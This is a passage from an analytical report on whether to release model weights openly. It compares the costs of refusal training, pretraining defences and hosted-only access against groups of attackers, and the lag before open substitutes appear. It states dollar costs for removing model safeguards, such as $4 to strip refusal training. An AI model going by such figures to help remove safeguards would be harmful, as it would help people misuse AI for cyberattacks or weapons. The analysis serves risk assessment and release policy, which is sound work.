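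The length of the head start is much less certain than the direction. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and chose the weekly cost of delay themselves. They note that a developer weighing its own costs of delay may choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

Unlike Commey's adversaries, theirs can't find a substitute during the head start. Commey's formula gives the chance that a defender deploys protection before the adversary finds one and before public release:

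μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's deployment rate per year, λ is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute per year, and τ is the head start in years. With Commey's value of μ = 2.5, a 168-day head start works 58% of the time if adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute. If they take an average of six months, it works 49% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would work only 56% of the time. In that case, extending the head start helps less than helping defenders deploy faster.

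### How soon a substitute arrives

The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long attackers must wait for a comparable open model. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

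Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its October estimate on GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found a shorter gap in hacking than in general ability, matching GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a model from February 2026 and its general ability to one from December 2025.

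Substitutes can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the other two.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fits these estimates. Anthropic limited access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the model was announced, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. That gap is slightly shorter than the 168 days Landolt and colleagues found.

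A gap between release dates is only a proxy, because an attacker may need weeks to get a new open model running, or may already have access to a closed one through a stolen account. A developer whose open model is already behind the closed frontier needs to know when a rival will publish an equally capable open model, which this gap doesn't measure.

### Three groups of attackers and three options

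The following example combines these elements for a developer with a model at the closed frontier. It covers three years and three groups of attackers.

| Group | Number | Budget each | Harm each per year | Group's harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Skilled | 40 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Well funded | 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

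The developer can publish the weights with ordinary refusal training, which costs nothing extra but which an attacker can remove for $4. It can publish them with a strong pretraining defence, which costs $4 million, nearly all of it in lost usefulness to honest users. Undoing that defence would cost an attacker $47,020, the earlier estimate for restoring filtered knowledge. Or the developer can offer only hosted access, with checks that prevent 90% of the harm. This costs $10 million because many honest users need their own copy.

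In the first row, the only substitute is to train a comparable model for $4.2 million, which no attacker can afford. Each later row changes only the assumption listed in it. The figures are total costs in millions of dollars, including all harm, and the lowest in each row is in bold.

| Assumption | Refusal training | Pretraining defence | Hosted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33.0 | **10.0** | 13.3 |
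| A substitute costs $10,000 | 33.0 | **22.0** | 29.5 |
| A substitute is free from the start | **33.0** | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| A substitute becomes free after 4 months | **33.0** | 34.0 | 39.7 |
| A substitute becomes free after 7 months | 33.0 | **31.8** | 37.2 |
| Each well-funded group has a 5% chance of publishing a stripped copy | 33.0 | **12.6** | 13.3 |
| The same chance is 20% | 33.0 | 19.7 | **13.3** |
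| Only computing gets cheaper, 4.2-fold a year | 33.0 | **10.0** | 16.9 |
| All costs fall 1.4-fold a year | 33.0 | **11.8** | 13.3 |
| All costs fall 4.2-fold a year | 33.0 | 19.6 | **16.9** |
| All costs fall 4.2-fold a year, and everyone who can pay has a 5% chance of publishing | 33.0 | 30.8 | **16.9** |

In the starting case, the pretraining defence stops the casual and skilled attackers and leaves only the well-funded groups. Hosting would stop most of these groups too, but preventing that extra harm is worth less than the benefits honest users would lose.

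Both stronger options are a waste of money once a free substitute is available. The pretraining defence prevents $9 million of harm a year, so it has to work for 5.3 months to justify its $4 million cost. The current range for hacking is 4 to 7 months, so the best choice depends on whether the true figure is above or below 5.3. But honest users might also switch to the substitute, which would reduce the cost of the defence and make it worthwhile sooner.

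The possibility of sharing makes hosting more attractive, because customers never receive the weights and so can't publish them. Hosting becomes the better choice once the chance that someone publishes soon after release exceeds about 12%, which corresponds to just over 6% for each well-funded group.

Falling costs change the choice only if they affect data and labour. Cheaper computing alone barely lowers the cost of undoing the defence, but it makes hosting less attractive, because well-funded groups can afford to train their own model after a year. If every cost falls 4.2-fold a year, skilled attackers can afford to undo the defence after about seven months. When they may also publish the result, the defence is barely better than refusal training. (The last row assumes that nobody gives away a model they trained themselves.)

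The total costs also depend on who does the harm. A model that could help with biological weapons, for example, might let each well-funded group do $10 million of harm a year instead of $1 million. Hosting would then cost $18.7 million in total and the pretraining defence $64 million.

A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would see costs of $3.3 million for refusal training, $4.6 million for the pretraining defence and $10.3 million for hosting. It would choose refusal training, although the public would be $23 million better off with the pretraining defence. It would choose the defence only if it counted at least 15% of the harm. If hosting earned it much more than open release, it might choose hosting with little regard to misuse.

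### What a developer would have to measure

A developer can determine some of these inputs before release, but must guess most of those that depend on attackers, rivals or its own users.

| Quantity | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to remove safeguards | Many attacks on small and medium models, most costing a few dollars or less | Informed attacks on protected models of leading size |
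| Data and skilled labour | Rough estimates only | Trials with people of known skill |
| Ability of the stripped model | Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss | The same test on rival models |
| Lost usefulness | Changes in benchmark scores | What honest users lose in money or time, and how often safeguards block defensive work |
| Time until a substitute appears | Gaps of about 3 to 7 months between comparable releases | When particular attackers and defenders can actually use one |
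| Number of attackers and their budgets | Counts of stripped models and the applications that use them | Budgets, and how many people a public release newly enables |
| Harm per attacker | No usable figure for language models | Losses traced to a particular model |
| Chance that someone publishes a stripped copy | Close to certain for ordinary refusals | An estimate for models with filtered knowledge |
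| Yearly fall in attack costs | Trends in chips and in general training methods | Trends in fine-tuning methods, data and labour |
| Speed of defenders | About 63 days on average to fix a known flaw in the software sector | The same figure for flaws that AI finds |

Commey suggests that when developers decide on a release, they write down their estimates for each group of attackers and defenders and the events that would reopen the decision. Such events include the release of new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and defenders failing to deploy the protections they promised.
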